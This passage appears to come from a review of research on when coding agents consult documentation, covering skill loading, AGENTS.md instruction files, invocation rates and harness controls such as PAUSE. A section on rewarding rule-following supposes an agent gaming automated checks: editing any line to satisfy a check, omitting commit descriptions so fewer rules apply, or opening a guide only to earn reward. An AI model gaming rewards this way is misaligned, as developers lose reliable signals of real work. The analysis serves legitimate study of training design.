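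Training with SelSkill on function calling made the model somewhat better at recognising what it already knew in another kind of task. Chen and colleagues gave the trained model a Wikipedia search as a skill and tested it on questions that Mallen and colleagues had collected to study popularity. It still searched for 57% of the questions about the most popular subjects, down from 78% before SelSkill. For the least popular subjects, it searched for 87%, down from 94%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.0% to 62.9%.

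### Why a record of successes overrates a document

Comparing both branches is expensive, and most teams have a cheaper record to hand: a log of the tasks on which an agent opened a document and whether it succeeded. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, show how badly such a log can mislead. They define the value of loading a skill as the average difference it makes:

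Δ = E[*U*(*Y*₁) − *U*(*Y*₀)]

*Y*₁ is the outcome of a task with the skill, *Y*₀ is the outcome of the same task without it, *U* converts an outcome to a number, and E is the average over tasks of the same kind for a given model. A log contains *Y*₁ but never *Y*₀, so the difference can't be calculated from it.

They ran 240 tasks both ways, with a different outcome on only 30 of them:

| | Right with the skill | Wrong with the skill |
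|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 204 | 7 |
| Wrong without it | 23 | 6 |

In a log of the runs with the skill, the agent succeeded on 227 of 240 tasks, or 0.946, but it would have got 204 of those right without the skill. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues score each task 1 if the skill fixed it, 0 if the skill spoiled it and ½ if it made no difference. The skill fixed 23 tasks and made no difference on 210, so the average is (23 + ½ × 210) / 240 = 0.533, where 0.5 would mean no net effect. The log gives a higher figure because it counts the 204 tasks that were right either way as 1 instead of ½, and only 6 tasks were wrong either way and count as 0 instead of ½. The easier the tasks, the more a log overstates how much a document helped.

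The counts also give the values in the formula for the value of reading. Without the skill, the agent was right on 211 of 240 tasks, so *p* was 0.88. The skill fixed 23 of the 29 wrong answers, so *q* was 0.79, and it spoiled 7 of the 211 right ones, so *h* was 0.03. The net gain was 16 right answers in 240 tasks, or one in 15. Loading the skill every time is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake is more than 15 times as bad as the overhead of loading the skill once.

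Guo and colleagues used the paired results to create SkillApt, a rule for deciding whether to give an agent a skill on a new task, without changing the model. The rule finds the five earlier tasks for that skill with the most similar wording and averages their scores, giving closer matches more weight and including one neutral score of ½. The agent gets the skill only if the average is above ½, so it doesn't get the skill when those earlier tasks were all ties.

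They tested it with GPT-5.6 Terra on 160 new tasks, using 20 skills with 12 earlier tasks each. The tasks were logic puzzles and medical calculations, not coding.

| Rule | Success | Loaded the skill | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9% | 0% | 856 |
| The model judges from the task and the skill's text | 91.3% | 98.8% | 1,812 |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% | 1,189 |
| Same rule, using only a log of successes | 91.3% | 99.4% | Not given |

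The model that decided for itself whether to load the skill did so almost every time, even though its instructions were to decline when the skill was unnecessary. It matched SkillApt's success but used about 50% more tokens. The same rule, when given only a log of successes, also loaded nearly everything, as the derivation predicts.

SkillApt probably learned which skills are useful more than which tasks need them. When the researchers ignored the wording of the task and used the first five earlier results for each skill, success was 89.4% with 25.0% of skills loaded, which was too close to the full rule's results to distinguish the two. Most of the gain over never loading came from five of the 20 skills. A team could get much of the same benefit by running a dozen tasks with and without each document and deleting the documents that make no difference.

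The 240 comparisons also required 480 runs. If those runs used about as many tokens as the later tasks, SkillApt would need roughly 1,000 more tasks to save that many tokens relative to the model that judged for itself. The results also varied on a second set of 12 skills and 240 tasks, where SkillApt succeeded on 87.1%, the self-judging model on 84.2% and the policy of never loading on 82.1%. SkillApt's lead there could easily be due to chance, but it still loaded skills less often than the self-judging model, 30.8% compared with 95.4%.

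Debugging is closer to a coding agent's work, and there a bad document can do more harm than a missing one. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes an agent that kept applying old fixes to errors that only looked familiar. For instance, an error about a locked SQLite database had nearly the same log output as one caused by an out-of-date database structure, but the two needed different repairs. The system learns whether to show the agent a stored fix from a score of +2 for showing a fix that works, +0.5 for correctly withholding a bad one and −4 for showing a bad one. If we count only these terms and *r* is the chance that the stored fix is right, showing it scores 2*r* − 4(1 − *r*) on average and withholding it scores 0.5(1 − *r*), so showing it is better only when *r* is above about 0.69.

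This kind of reward can penalize some mistakes more than others, unlike the question-answering rewards in the previous section. The evidence that it works is weak. The system succeeded in 60.5% of 200 test cases and never showed a bad fix, but these were replays scored from stored labels, and no coding agent acted on the advice.

### Training models to use new information and to explore

An agent that looks something up at the right time still has to use what it finds, and its stored knowledge can interfere. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow notes about changes to libraries. The researchers took about 2,000 changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote code for the old and new versions of each function, and human experts checked it. In training, the model saw the note and the old code and had to write the new code.

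The test used 670 programming tasks built around invented library changes, and each prompt included a note about the change. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters solved 67.3% of the tasks before training and 78.7% after the better of two reinforcement learning methods. The untrained 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower, at 75.7%. Reinforcement learning lowered the smaller model's score on a general coding test by about two points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it by more than ten.

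ReCode therefore teaches models to apply a document, which raises *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error. It does not teach them to look for one, because the document is always in the prompt and always relevant. A model trained only on correct documents might also become too ready to follow a wrong or outdated one, though ReCode does not test this.

When a function has no documentation, an agent can learn what it does only by calling it. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested this with 741 small Python functions whose code was hidden. The model starts with two examples of inputs and outputs, can call the function a limited number of times, and then describes what the function does. The strongest model, Claude 4 Opus, failed to describe more than 45% of the functions accurately. Most models did no better when they could call the function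 than when they had only the two examples.

The models usually stopped too soon. Among the failures of the three strongest, 48.7% came from too little exploration, where the model tried ordinary inputs and never looked for one that would prove its guess wrong. Another 43.3% came from faulty reasoning about results it already had. In one case, a function returned true only if an uppercase letter followed a lowercase one. Claude 4 Opus saw that "ABC" gave false, but concluded that the function returned true for any text containing an uppercase letter. Kaddour and colleagues found the same overconfidence when coding agents predicted their own success, and here it led the models to stop looking.

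A reward based on tests is a poor fit here because no test can show whether a particular input was a good one to try. Ashok and colleagues instead used a second copy of the model as a judge and gave it the correct description of the function, which the agent in training never saw. The judge rewarded inputs that tested the agent's current guess, and penalised stopping when the guess was wrong or continuing when it was right.

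After training, the models called the functions more often and with more varied inputs. Their descriptions scored 0.13 points higher on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and code written from those descriptions matched the hidden function on 6.3 percentage points more of the test inputs. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters caught up with GPT-5-mini. The trained models did no better than before when they had only the two starting examples, which suggests that they had learned to explore and not just to guess better. The gain is modest, but this is the most direct evidence that training can correct a model's tendency to stop looking too soon.

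### What a reward for passing tests teaches

Reinforcement learning for coding agents commonly rewards a model when its code passes hidden tests. This works well for teaching a model to look up the functions of an out-of-date library, since a wrong call makes a test fail and a model that checks the manual earns more reward. But it doesn't reward reading a rule that no test checks.

If tests decided what counts as success, SkillApt and SelSkill would treat Jinja's contribution guide as unnecessary, as Tang and colleagues' method would. The patch passes with or without a changelog entry, so SkillApt would record a tie every time and never load the guide. SelSkill would train the agent not to read the guide, because it prefers the shorter continuation when both succeed, and opening the guide and writing a changelog entry both add steps.

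Guo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A tie in their data means only that the scoring program found no difference between two answers, and one may still be less complete or robust.

Repoformer measures similarity to the original code, which avoids part of the problem because the original follows many of the project's conventions. ReCode uses a similar measure because a model can leave an old function in place and still write working code, so passing the tests would not show that it had moved to the new version. However, a correct solution written in a different way scores poorly on these measures, and a short text like a changelog entry barely affects the score of a large change.

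Rewarding rule-following directly avoids this drawback, and Dang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much weight that reward would need. Their local file of rules raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average and lowered the resolve rate by 0.8 points in the OpenHands harness. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests plus a weight *w* times the share of rules obeyed, reading the file changes the average reward by 0.0875*w* − 0.008. This is positive once *w* is above about 0.09, so even a small weight would favor reading the file, ignoring the time it takes.

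Writing a reward that an agent can't exploit is harder. The flaws in Dang and colleagues' automatic checks are tolerable in a benchmark, but training would push an agent towards whatever the checks accept. It could learn to satisfy the scikit-learn check by changing any line in the API reference list, or to omit commit descriptions so that fewer rules apply.

Rewarding an agent for opening the guide would be simpler, but the agent could earn that reward by opening it before every task and ignoring the contents. It would learn to open the guide every time, which a harness can arrange without training. To learn when reading matters, the agent also needs examples where skipping the guide was the better choice.

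SelSkill's comparisons could supply both kinds of example for a coding agent if the score covered tests and project rules. The software would copy a run at the point where the agent is about to edit or commit, then continue it with and without the guide. Each comparison would require finishing the task twice, and many of the results would be misleading because of chance. Suppose reading makes no difference on a task and the agent succeeds half the time. If the two continuations are independent, exactly one succeeds in half of all comparisons, and the method would count that chance difference as evidence for or against reading. Repeating each continuation several times would reduce the noise but multiply the computation, which is already much greater for a long coding task than for a household job in a text simulator.

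## Does documentation that is always in view beat documentation the agent must choose to open?

Developers can leave an agent fewer decisions about reading, instead of training it to make them better, by putting the documentation, or a guide to it, in the instruction file that the harness loads at the start. In the best-known test, this beat a skill, which the agent must choose to open, by a wide margin on tasks that depended on facts the model had never seen. On ordinary repair tasks, instruction files have made little or no difference to how many the agent solves.

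### The Next.js test

In its January 2026 test, Vercel had coding agents write code with functions new in Next.js 16. It compared four setups: no documentation, a skill containing the documentation, the same skill plus an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it, and an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md with no skill.

| Setup | Code builds | Passes style checks | Passes tests | Overall pass rate |
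|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill and instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only the skill available, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was the same as with no documentation. With the instruction, the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases, and its pass rate rose to 79%. With the index, its pass rate was 100%.

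The index is 8 kilobytes of text that lists the directories and file names of the Next.js documentation. The files are in a folder in the project. Vercel's setup command detects which version of Next.js the project uses and downloads the documentation for that version, so the agent doesn't get pages for a different one. The index opens with an instruction to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning" on Next.js tasks.

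The agent still had to choose which files to open, if any, so this was not forced reading. Vercel attributes the result partly to the lack of a decision point, but the index removed only the decision to open the skill. The index probably made the remaining decision easier, because an agent that needs to know about caching can see a file on caching in the list, whereas a skill has one description for everything in it. Vercel does not report how often the agents opened the files.

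Whether the agent opens the documentation can't be the whole explanation either. With the instruction, the agent opened the skill in nearly every case and still failed about a fifth of the tasks, so most of those failures must have happened after it opened the skill.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, copied its patterns and overlooked what the project needed. It did better when told to explore the project first and then open the skill. One task used a new caching feature that required changes to a page and to the project's configuration file. The agent that read the documentation first wrote the page correctly but missed the configuration file, while the one that explored first changed both.

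A plausible reason is that the agent commits to a plan based on whatever it reads first. Microsoft's Trinder made a similar argument about agents that plan from stored knowledge before opening any page. But Vercel describes only this one task and gives no pass rates for the two wordings, so its example is weak evidence that reading the project first is generally better.

The test has other limits. Vercel makes Next.js and wants agents to use it well. Its post does not name the model. Vercel also rewrote the test suite during the study to remove ambiguous tasks and add functions that models had not seen in training. Testing unfamiliar functions is a reasonable way to find out whether documentation can help, but it makes the 47-point gain a poor guide to everyday work, where most tasks use older functions.

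The suite was also small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table fits a suite of 19, which would make the overall results 10, 10, 15 and 19 tasks passed. If this inference from the rounding is right, the index fixed all nine tasks that the agent failed without documentation and broke none, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tests. The index beat the skill with an instruction on only four tasks and lost on none, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The fall in test passes from 63% to 58% when the skill was available, which Vercel suggests may be a sign of distraction, would be a single task.

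### Instruction files on ordinary repairs

Most instruction files describe the project, its commands and its conventions, and don't contain an index of new documentation. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help agents fix bugs and add features. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and a new benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each agent attempted every task once with no instruction file and once with a file that a model had generated from the project. On the 138 new tasks, each agent also made an attempt with the developers' file.

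The generated files lowered the resolve rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so it is only modest evidence. Generated files may add little because a model writes them from the same code the next agent can read.

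The files did change how the agents worked, leading them to run more tests, search more and read more files. Agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also took more steps, and generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%. The agents evidently followed the instructions, but this rarely turned a failure into a success.

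Instruction files often include an overview of the project's directories, but these overviews did not help agents find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix changed, and the instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any of the four agents. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

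Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared always-loaded and on-demand documentation directly, using real changes to three Python projects: a package manager, a toolkit for Google's Firebase service and a compiler for blockchain programs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with each task run three times in each of three setups, for 288 runs. In the on-demand setup, the project contained wiki pages, and the agent's starting instructions included a hint to consult them.

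| Setup | Claude Code, 45 runs | Codex, 51 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No project documentation | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are all small enough to be due to chance. In two of the three projects, the wiki was also 10 to 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md file, so the setups differed in content as well as delivery.

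The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Khatri estimates that it would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also uninformative because an agent either always passed or always failed them. Gloaguen and colleagues used far more tasks and also found no clear effect, so a large benefit on this kind of work is unlikely.

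The evidence on speed and cost is contradictory. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the developers' files raised GPT-5.2's average cost per task in Codex from $0.38 to $0.54.

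The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Output is a small part of the text an agent processes, and in Lulla and colleagues' test the median total, including input, barely changed. They also limited the tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and chose instruction files that covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose. They did not test whether the code was correct, though they checked 50 of the results to make sure the agents had made a real attempt.

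A result from Khatri's compiler project suggests that an instruction file saves time when it tells the agent something that would be slow to discover. The file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times when the harness loaded the file at the start, and 1.67 times with the wiki page. Average running time fell by about 24% in both setups with the warning. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it after the main analysis, but the explanation is plausible because the agent can't tell from the code that the suite is slow.

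### New facts or better fixes?

Without documentation, Vercel's agent and Khatri's Claude Code agent both passed 53% of the time. With always-loaded text, Vercel's agent passed 100% and Khatri's 56%. In the formula for the value of reading, both agents had the same *p*, the chance of being right without the document. The difference comes from *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error, which was 1 in Vercel's test and close to 0 in Khatri's. A low pass rate without documentation therefore doesn't show that an agent needs it.

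*q* probably differs because the tasks required different things. An agent can't deduce the name and behaviour of a function introduced after its model was trained, but it can write correct code once it has read the documentation. In the repair tasks, the agents mostly had the facts but got the fix wrong. Khatri examined four tasks that agents nearly passed. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced an error. In another, it knew from the code which rule the compiler had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly.

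Khatri then reran the two tasks most closely related to the projects' conventions. The AGENTS.md file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. On the Firebase task, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no documentation, one of three with the file always loaded, and none with the wiki.

The Firebase task weakens this explanation. It required the code to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then retried. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a file with the line "refresh tokens before they expire" would presumably have prevented it. Whether a failure comes from missing knowledge therefore depends partly on how specific the documentation could have been. Khatri tested only the files that the projects already had and leaves open whether a file written for the task would help. Gloaguen and colleagues point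 out that Python may also favour the no-documentation setup, because models have seen so much of it and its tools in training.

The best test of the explanation would be to give the same agent both kinds of task in one experiment, which nobody has done yet. The existing studies judge code by hidden tests, so they would also miss the benefit of a file of contribution rules like the one in SWE-CC.

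### What belongs in the instruction file

When agents lack facts, the text in view can point to the documentation, list its pages or state directly what to do. Bluchet (2026), in *Coding agents skip API Platform unless AGENTS.md says what to build*, compared some of these options for API Platform, a framework he maintains. It generates web APIs in PHP and builds on another framework, Symfony. Agents using Claude Haiku often wrote their own Symfony code to handle requests and switched off the API Platform features that would have done the work. They learned how to do this by searching the framework's source code, not from the documentation.

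Bluchet gave agents a specification for a bookshop API that suits the framework's built-in features. He ran four setups three times each:

- With no instructions, most agents bypassed the framework.
- With the official AGENTS.md, a file of about 2,400 characters that points to the documentation, agents bypassed it in two of three runs.
- With the same file and 15 skills, agents did better, but they never opened a skill.
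- With an AGENTS.md that Bluchet wrote for the test, agents used the framework as intended clearly more often than with the official file.

The new file starts with a decision, "Build every endpoint with API Platform, not with Symfony controllers", then gives the reason for it and a recipe for each kind of extension. Bluchet thinks a pointer to the documentation shows an agent where to learn but not what to build.

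The test is tiny, and Bluchet wrote his file knowing what the specification asked for. The skills setup also suggests how noisy the results are. The agent opened none of the 15 skills, so the only extra text it had was their names and descriptions, yet its results differed from those with the official file alone. But the case shows that hidden tests can miss whether an agent uses a framework as intended. In earlier trials, the agents that bypassed the framework passed all 281 automatic checks, while those that used it as intended passed 270 to 278, mostly because of bugs in API Platform itself.

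Vercel's index is also a pointer, and it worked much better than Bluchet's official file. It names individual pages stored on the same machine, and the tasks fail if the agent guesses. Bluchet's agents could get a working API without reading anything, so they had less reason to follow the pointer. Storing the documentation locally probably helps too, since SWE-CC's agents usually opened a local file of rules but seldom fetched the same kind of information from a web address.

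Putting all the documentation in view can make an agent perform worse. *EconSkills* (2026) tested this with agents that use websites to answer questions about live economic data, not with coding agents. They succeeded on 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 11.4% with all 50 skills in the context, and 28.3% with five skills that a search had selected for the task. A short list of what exists can sometimes replace the text itself: Vercel cut its index from about 40 kilobytes to 8 with no loss in performance.

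The quality of the text can matter more than how the agent gets it. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* tested agents building on the company's website platform, using either documentation read over the web or skills that condensed it. On tasks that extended a Wix app, agents completed 85% with improved documentation and 78% with skills. On tasks that used the company's web API, both groups completed 80%, and the documentation group was 31% faster but used more tokens.

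Small mistakes in the skills accounted for much of their token use. One skill had instructions to build a component with a popular library, but the project was set up for Wix's own. The agent built it, found the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the improved documentation. Where the skills were accurate, agents used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than with documentation.

Wix's comparison slightly favours the documentation, because the writers had corrected it after studying how agents failed. If the 250 runs were spread evenly over the two kinds of task and three setups, the gap between 85% and 78% is about three runs. The agents also judged whether they had completed the task themselves, and such judgments are often wrong. Wix recorded the token counts and times automatically, so they don't have this problem.

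### How often agents open a skill

Vercel's 56% is one of several measurements of how often agents ignore an available skill, and the rate varies widely between models. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The agents then audited 40 real projects containing 120 known flaws in total, with no instruction in the task to use the skills.

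| Model and harness | Audits in which it opened a skill | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
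| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

In the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 opened skills in every audit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never opened one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was also near zero in all three harnesses it ran in, so the model evidently matters more than the harness. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between models to capability, but Claude Opus 4.8 never opened a skill either, even though it found more flaws without skills than any model except GPT-5.5. Training, or how each model responds to a list of skills, may matter more than general ability.

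GPT-5.5 found 18 more flaws with skills available, the only large change in this table. Opus 4.8 found two more without opening any skills, so the small differences probably don't come from reading them. Gao and colleagues plausibly infer that the other models gained little because they rarely used the skills, but did not test this by making those models open them.

An agent that rarely opens a skill isn't always making a mistake. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) installed a skill that described how a well-known expert thinks, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 opened it in 5 of 16 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. The skill was a profile of a person, not documentation. Without it, the agent found at least 95% of the problems planted in engineering tasks, so it lost almost nothing by skipping the skill. An audit skill, in contrast, is relevant to every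 audit.

Agents choose skills fairly well when asked to. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a study of skills in general, agents had to pick the useful skills for a task from a list without doing the task. With five candidates, 70.0% of their picks were right, and with 100 candidates 63.7% were, a small drop for a list 20 times as long. They often erred by adding irrelevant skills to the right one. Failing to open any skill is a different problem, and better skill descriptions may not solve it if the agent never considers the list.

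*Skill Roulette* is the most thorough attempt to find out what changes the invocation rate, but Lee and colleagues have published only the plan so far. They plan 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and a harness called Pi. In each trial, an agent works on a small JavaScript web server, usually with one skill that matches the task and three that don't. A trial counts as an invocation if a tool call returns any text from the skill's main file.

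The researchers will test nine hypotheses by varying how detailed a skill's name and description are, how many other skills are available (up to 139), how the user words the task and how many tasks come at once. Several of the experiments bear on Vercel's findings. One adds instructions of increasing strength, from "Use skills where relevant" to an order to use a named skill. Some of its trials have no skill that fits the task, to test whether strong wording makes agents open irrelevant ones. Another adds a request to collect information before acting. A third puts an instruction against using skills in five places, including a code comment, the contribution guide and the instruction file, to test whether location changes its effect.

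The study will be better at showing what changes how often the agent opens the right skill than how often it does so in practice. Before the main trials, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must open the right skill in all 60 trials of each task. The researchers will revise any task or skill that falls short, so that a later drop reflects the change they made and not a poor match between task and skill. Most conditions will have only ten trials, so a difference between two of them will be statistically significant only if it is at least 40 percentage points. The skills contain generic instructions, so the trials can't show whether opening one helps.

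### Why opened skills look better than they are

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) is the study in Zhang's review in which skills looked helpful but did harm. Cho and Park tested 17 models on short programming and mathematics problems. The models could search a small library of skills, nine of them for programming, and each search returned the full text of the three best matches. Cho and Park also ran every problem without the library, to compare each model's results on the same problem with and without skills.

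Comparing tasks where an agent retrieved skills with tasks where it didn't can mislead. Suppose an agent retrieves skills on 40 easy tasks and solves 32 of them, but skips skills on 40 hard tasks and solves 16. Its success rate is 80% where it retrieved and 40% where it didn't, so retrieval seems to add 40 points. But suppose that without skills it would have solved 36 of the easy tasks and still 16 of the hard ones. Then retrieval lowered its success rate on the easy tasks by 10 points, from 90% to 80%.

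The table gives both comparisons for six of the models on one sample of 80 programming problems.

| Model | Problems with retrieval compared with problems without it | Same problems with and without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69.8 points | +4.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +31.6 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +6.2 | −15.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.1 | +7.0 |
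| Mistral Small 24B | −27.2 | −22.5 |

The right-hand column covers only the problems on which the model retrieved something. DeepSeek-V3.2 seemed to gain nearly 32 points from retrieval but did 9 points worse on those problems than it did without the library. Cho and Park report 52 results for programming, from 13 models on four sets of problems, and the two comparisons pointed in opposite directions in 17 of them. In ten of those, retrieval looked helpful, but the model did worse with it on the same problems. In the other seven, retrieval looked harmful, but the model did better with it on the same problems. Across all 52 results, the comparison on the same problems was negative in 34 and positive in 12.

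The contents of the skills don't seem to explain the harm. For the two models with the strongest reversals, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Cho and Park replaced the skills with filler text, irrelevant skills or deliberately misleading ones. The models did worse with every kind of text, and the real skills were no better than the replacements. A language model reviewed 85 cases in which these two models failed only with the library, and its most common finding was that the answer showed no sign of using the retrieved text. The search or the extra text may have disrupted work that the models could already do.

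These were short problems that each model answered in a single pass, and most of the models are old, so the size of the harm may not carry over to coding agents on long tasks. Whether a model retrieves can also depend on how the run is going, which distorts comparisons between runs with retrieval and runs without skills, even on the same problems. Zhang gives an extreme example in which an agent solves each task half the time, skills make no difference, and the agent retrieves one only in runs that are going to succeed. All the runs with retrieval succeed, while separate runs without skills succeed half the time, so the skills seem to add 50 percentage points. If the agent instead retrieved only when a run was going badly, skills with no effect would seem to lower the success rate, which may explain some of Cho and Park's negative figures.

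Vercel, Gloaguen and colleagues, and Khatri all compared results over every task, whether or not the agent opened any documentation, so their disagreement can't come from agents choosing which tasks to read documentation for.

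## Does it help to stop the agent before its first edit?

An agent with an index of documentation in its instruction file still decides which pages to open. A harness can instead block edits until the agent has explored the project, read a certain file or received advice. Most tests of these controls measured something other than reading documentation. The most striking results come from PAUSE, a system that stops an agent at its first edit and gives it a repair plan from another model.

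### Research phases and read-only modes

The mildest control is to prompt the agent to do research first. Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users start larger tasks in plan mode, where the agent reads files and answers questions but changes nothing until the user approves a plan. It advises skipping plan mode when the user could describe the change in one sentence. Plan mode prevents edits but doesn't require any particular reading, so an agent can propose a plan without opening the contribution guide.

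Other developers have built stricter versions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that hands planning to a subagent with read-only tools. In an earlier design, the main agent switched itself into a planning mode, but it sometimes failed to switch back and could not edit until a person stepped in. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) comes closer to forcing the agent to consult documentation. Before proposing anything, the agent must fill in a table confirming every technical claim against a source it has opened, and the user must approve the resulting specification before the next stage starts.

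The evidence that adding a phase before the first edit improves the code is mixed. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four older models. The standard prompt tells the agent to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Agents solved fewer tasks without this plan and more when the harness repeated it every five steps. But they did worse with a poor plan than with none, and an extra early phase could lower success if it clashed with how the model already worked, even when the phase was good practice. None of the eight variants added a step for reading documentation, but such a step could have the same problem.

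*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of planning, in which the agent writes a task plan at the start and updates it as it works. The weaker of the four models solved more tasks with the plan, but at a higher cost. For the stronger ones, the plan mainly saved money and barely changed accuracy.

Time for research also helps little if the agent doesn't know what to look for. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) introduces 64 tasks whose instructions omit requirements that the agent could discover from the project's code, records or behaviour. In one, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a way to retry payments. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would usually charge the customer twice. Across eight frontier models, success rates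 were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions, and a plan mode didn't close the gap. Some agents never opened the record they needed, and others had the evidence in their own output but didn't use it.

### Edit tools that refuse

An edit tool can also block changes to a file that the agent has not read. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code always applies this rule to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models. A read that the harness cut short doesn't count. Newer models can edit an unread file if the read tool is available and reading the file would not need the user's permission.

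For every model, the tool still requires the text being replaced to match the file exactly, so an edit based on a wrong memory of the file usually fails. Anthropic has also stopped giving newer models its task-list tools by default, because those models keep track of long tasks without a written checklist. Both changes fit Fan and colleagues' finding that stronger models need less support, but Anthropic gives no test results for either. Fan and colleagues' harness includes a read-before-edit check, but they never varied it separately, so its effect is unknown.

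Developers can put the same rule in the prompt, where the agent may ignore it. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose instructions once mentioned its project file only in a section about self-improvement. The agent opened that file first in 46% of cases. The current prompt starts every task with mandatory reads and forbids editing a file before reading it. Anthropic calls such instructions advisory. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends hooks, which are scripts the harness runs at fixed points.

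These edit rules cover only the file the agent is about to change. They protect against misunderstanding the code, but they would not have made the agent working on Jinja read the contribution guide, which it had no need to edit. A developer could write a hook that blocks the first edit until the agent has opened the guide, though none of these sources tests one.

### How PAUSE intervenes

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts by measuring when an agent first edits the source code, not counting edits to scratch files or scripts for reproducing the bug. It uses 500 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified by an agent running Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model. In the 476 runs with a source edit, the first one came at a median of 60% of the way through the agent's actions. This agent investigated for much longer than the old models that patched in their first step, yet it solved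 only about half of the tasks.

PAUSE uses that first edit as its signal:

1. The harness checks each action before carrying it out. When the agent first asks to edit a source file, the harness blocks the request.
2. A second model, the planner, receives the task and a transcript of the run so far, without the blocked edit. It has no tools and can't open files.
3. The planner writes one plan that names the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the intended repair.
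4. The harness adds the plan to the agent's conversation. The agent keeps its context and files, chooses its next action and receives no further advice.

The researchers compared PAUSE with two other ways of advising an agent during a run. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as repetition or skipped phases, and then calls an advisor. SICA has an overseer model review the run periodically and decide whether to intervene. In every case the agent was SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder, and the advice came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

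| Method | Verified: resolve rate | Verified: cost of advice | Multilingual: resolve rate | Multilingual: cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.2% | $0 | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26.10 | 39.3% | $16.41 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26.13 | 43.0% | $23.68 |
| SICA | 67.6% | $231.71 | 44.3% | $159.63 |

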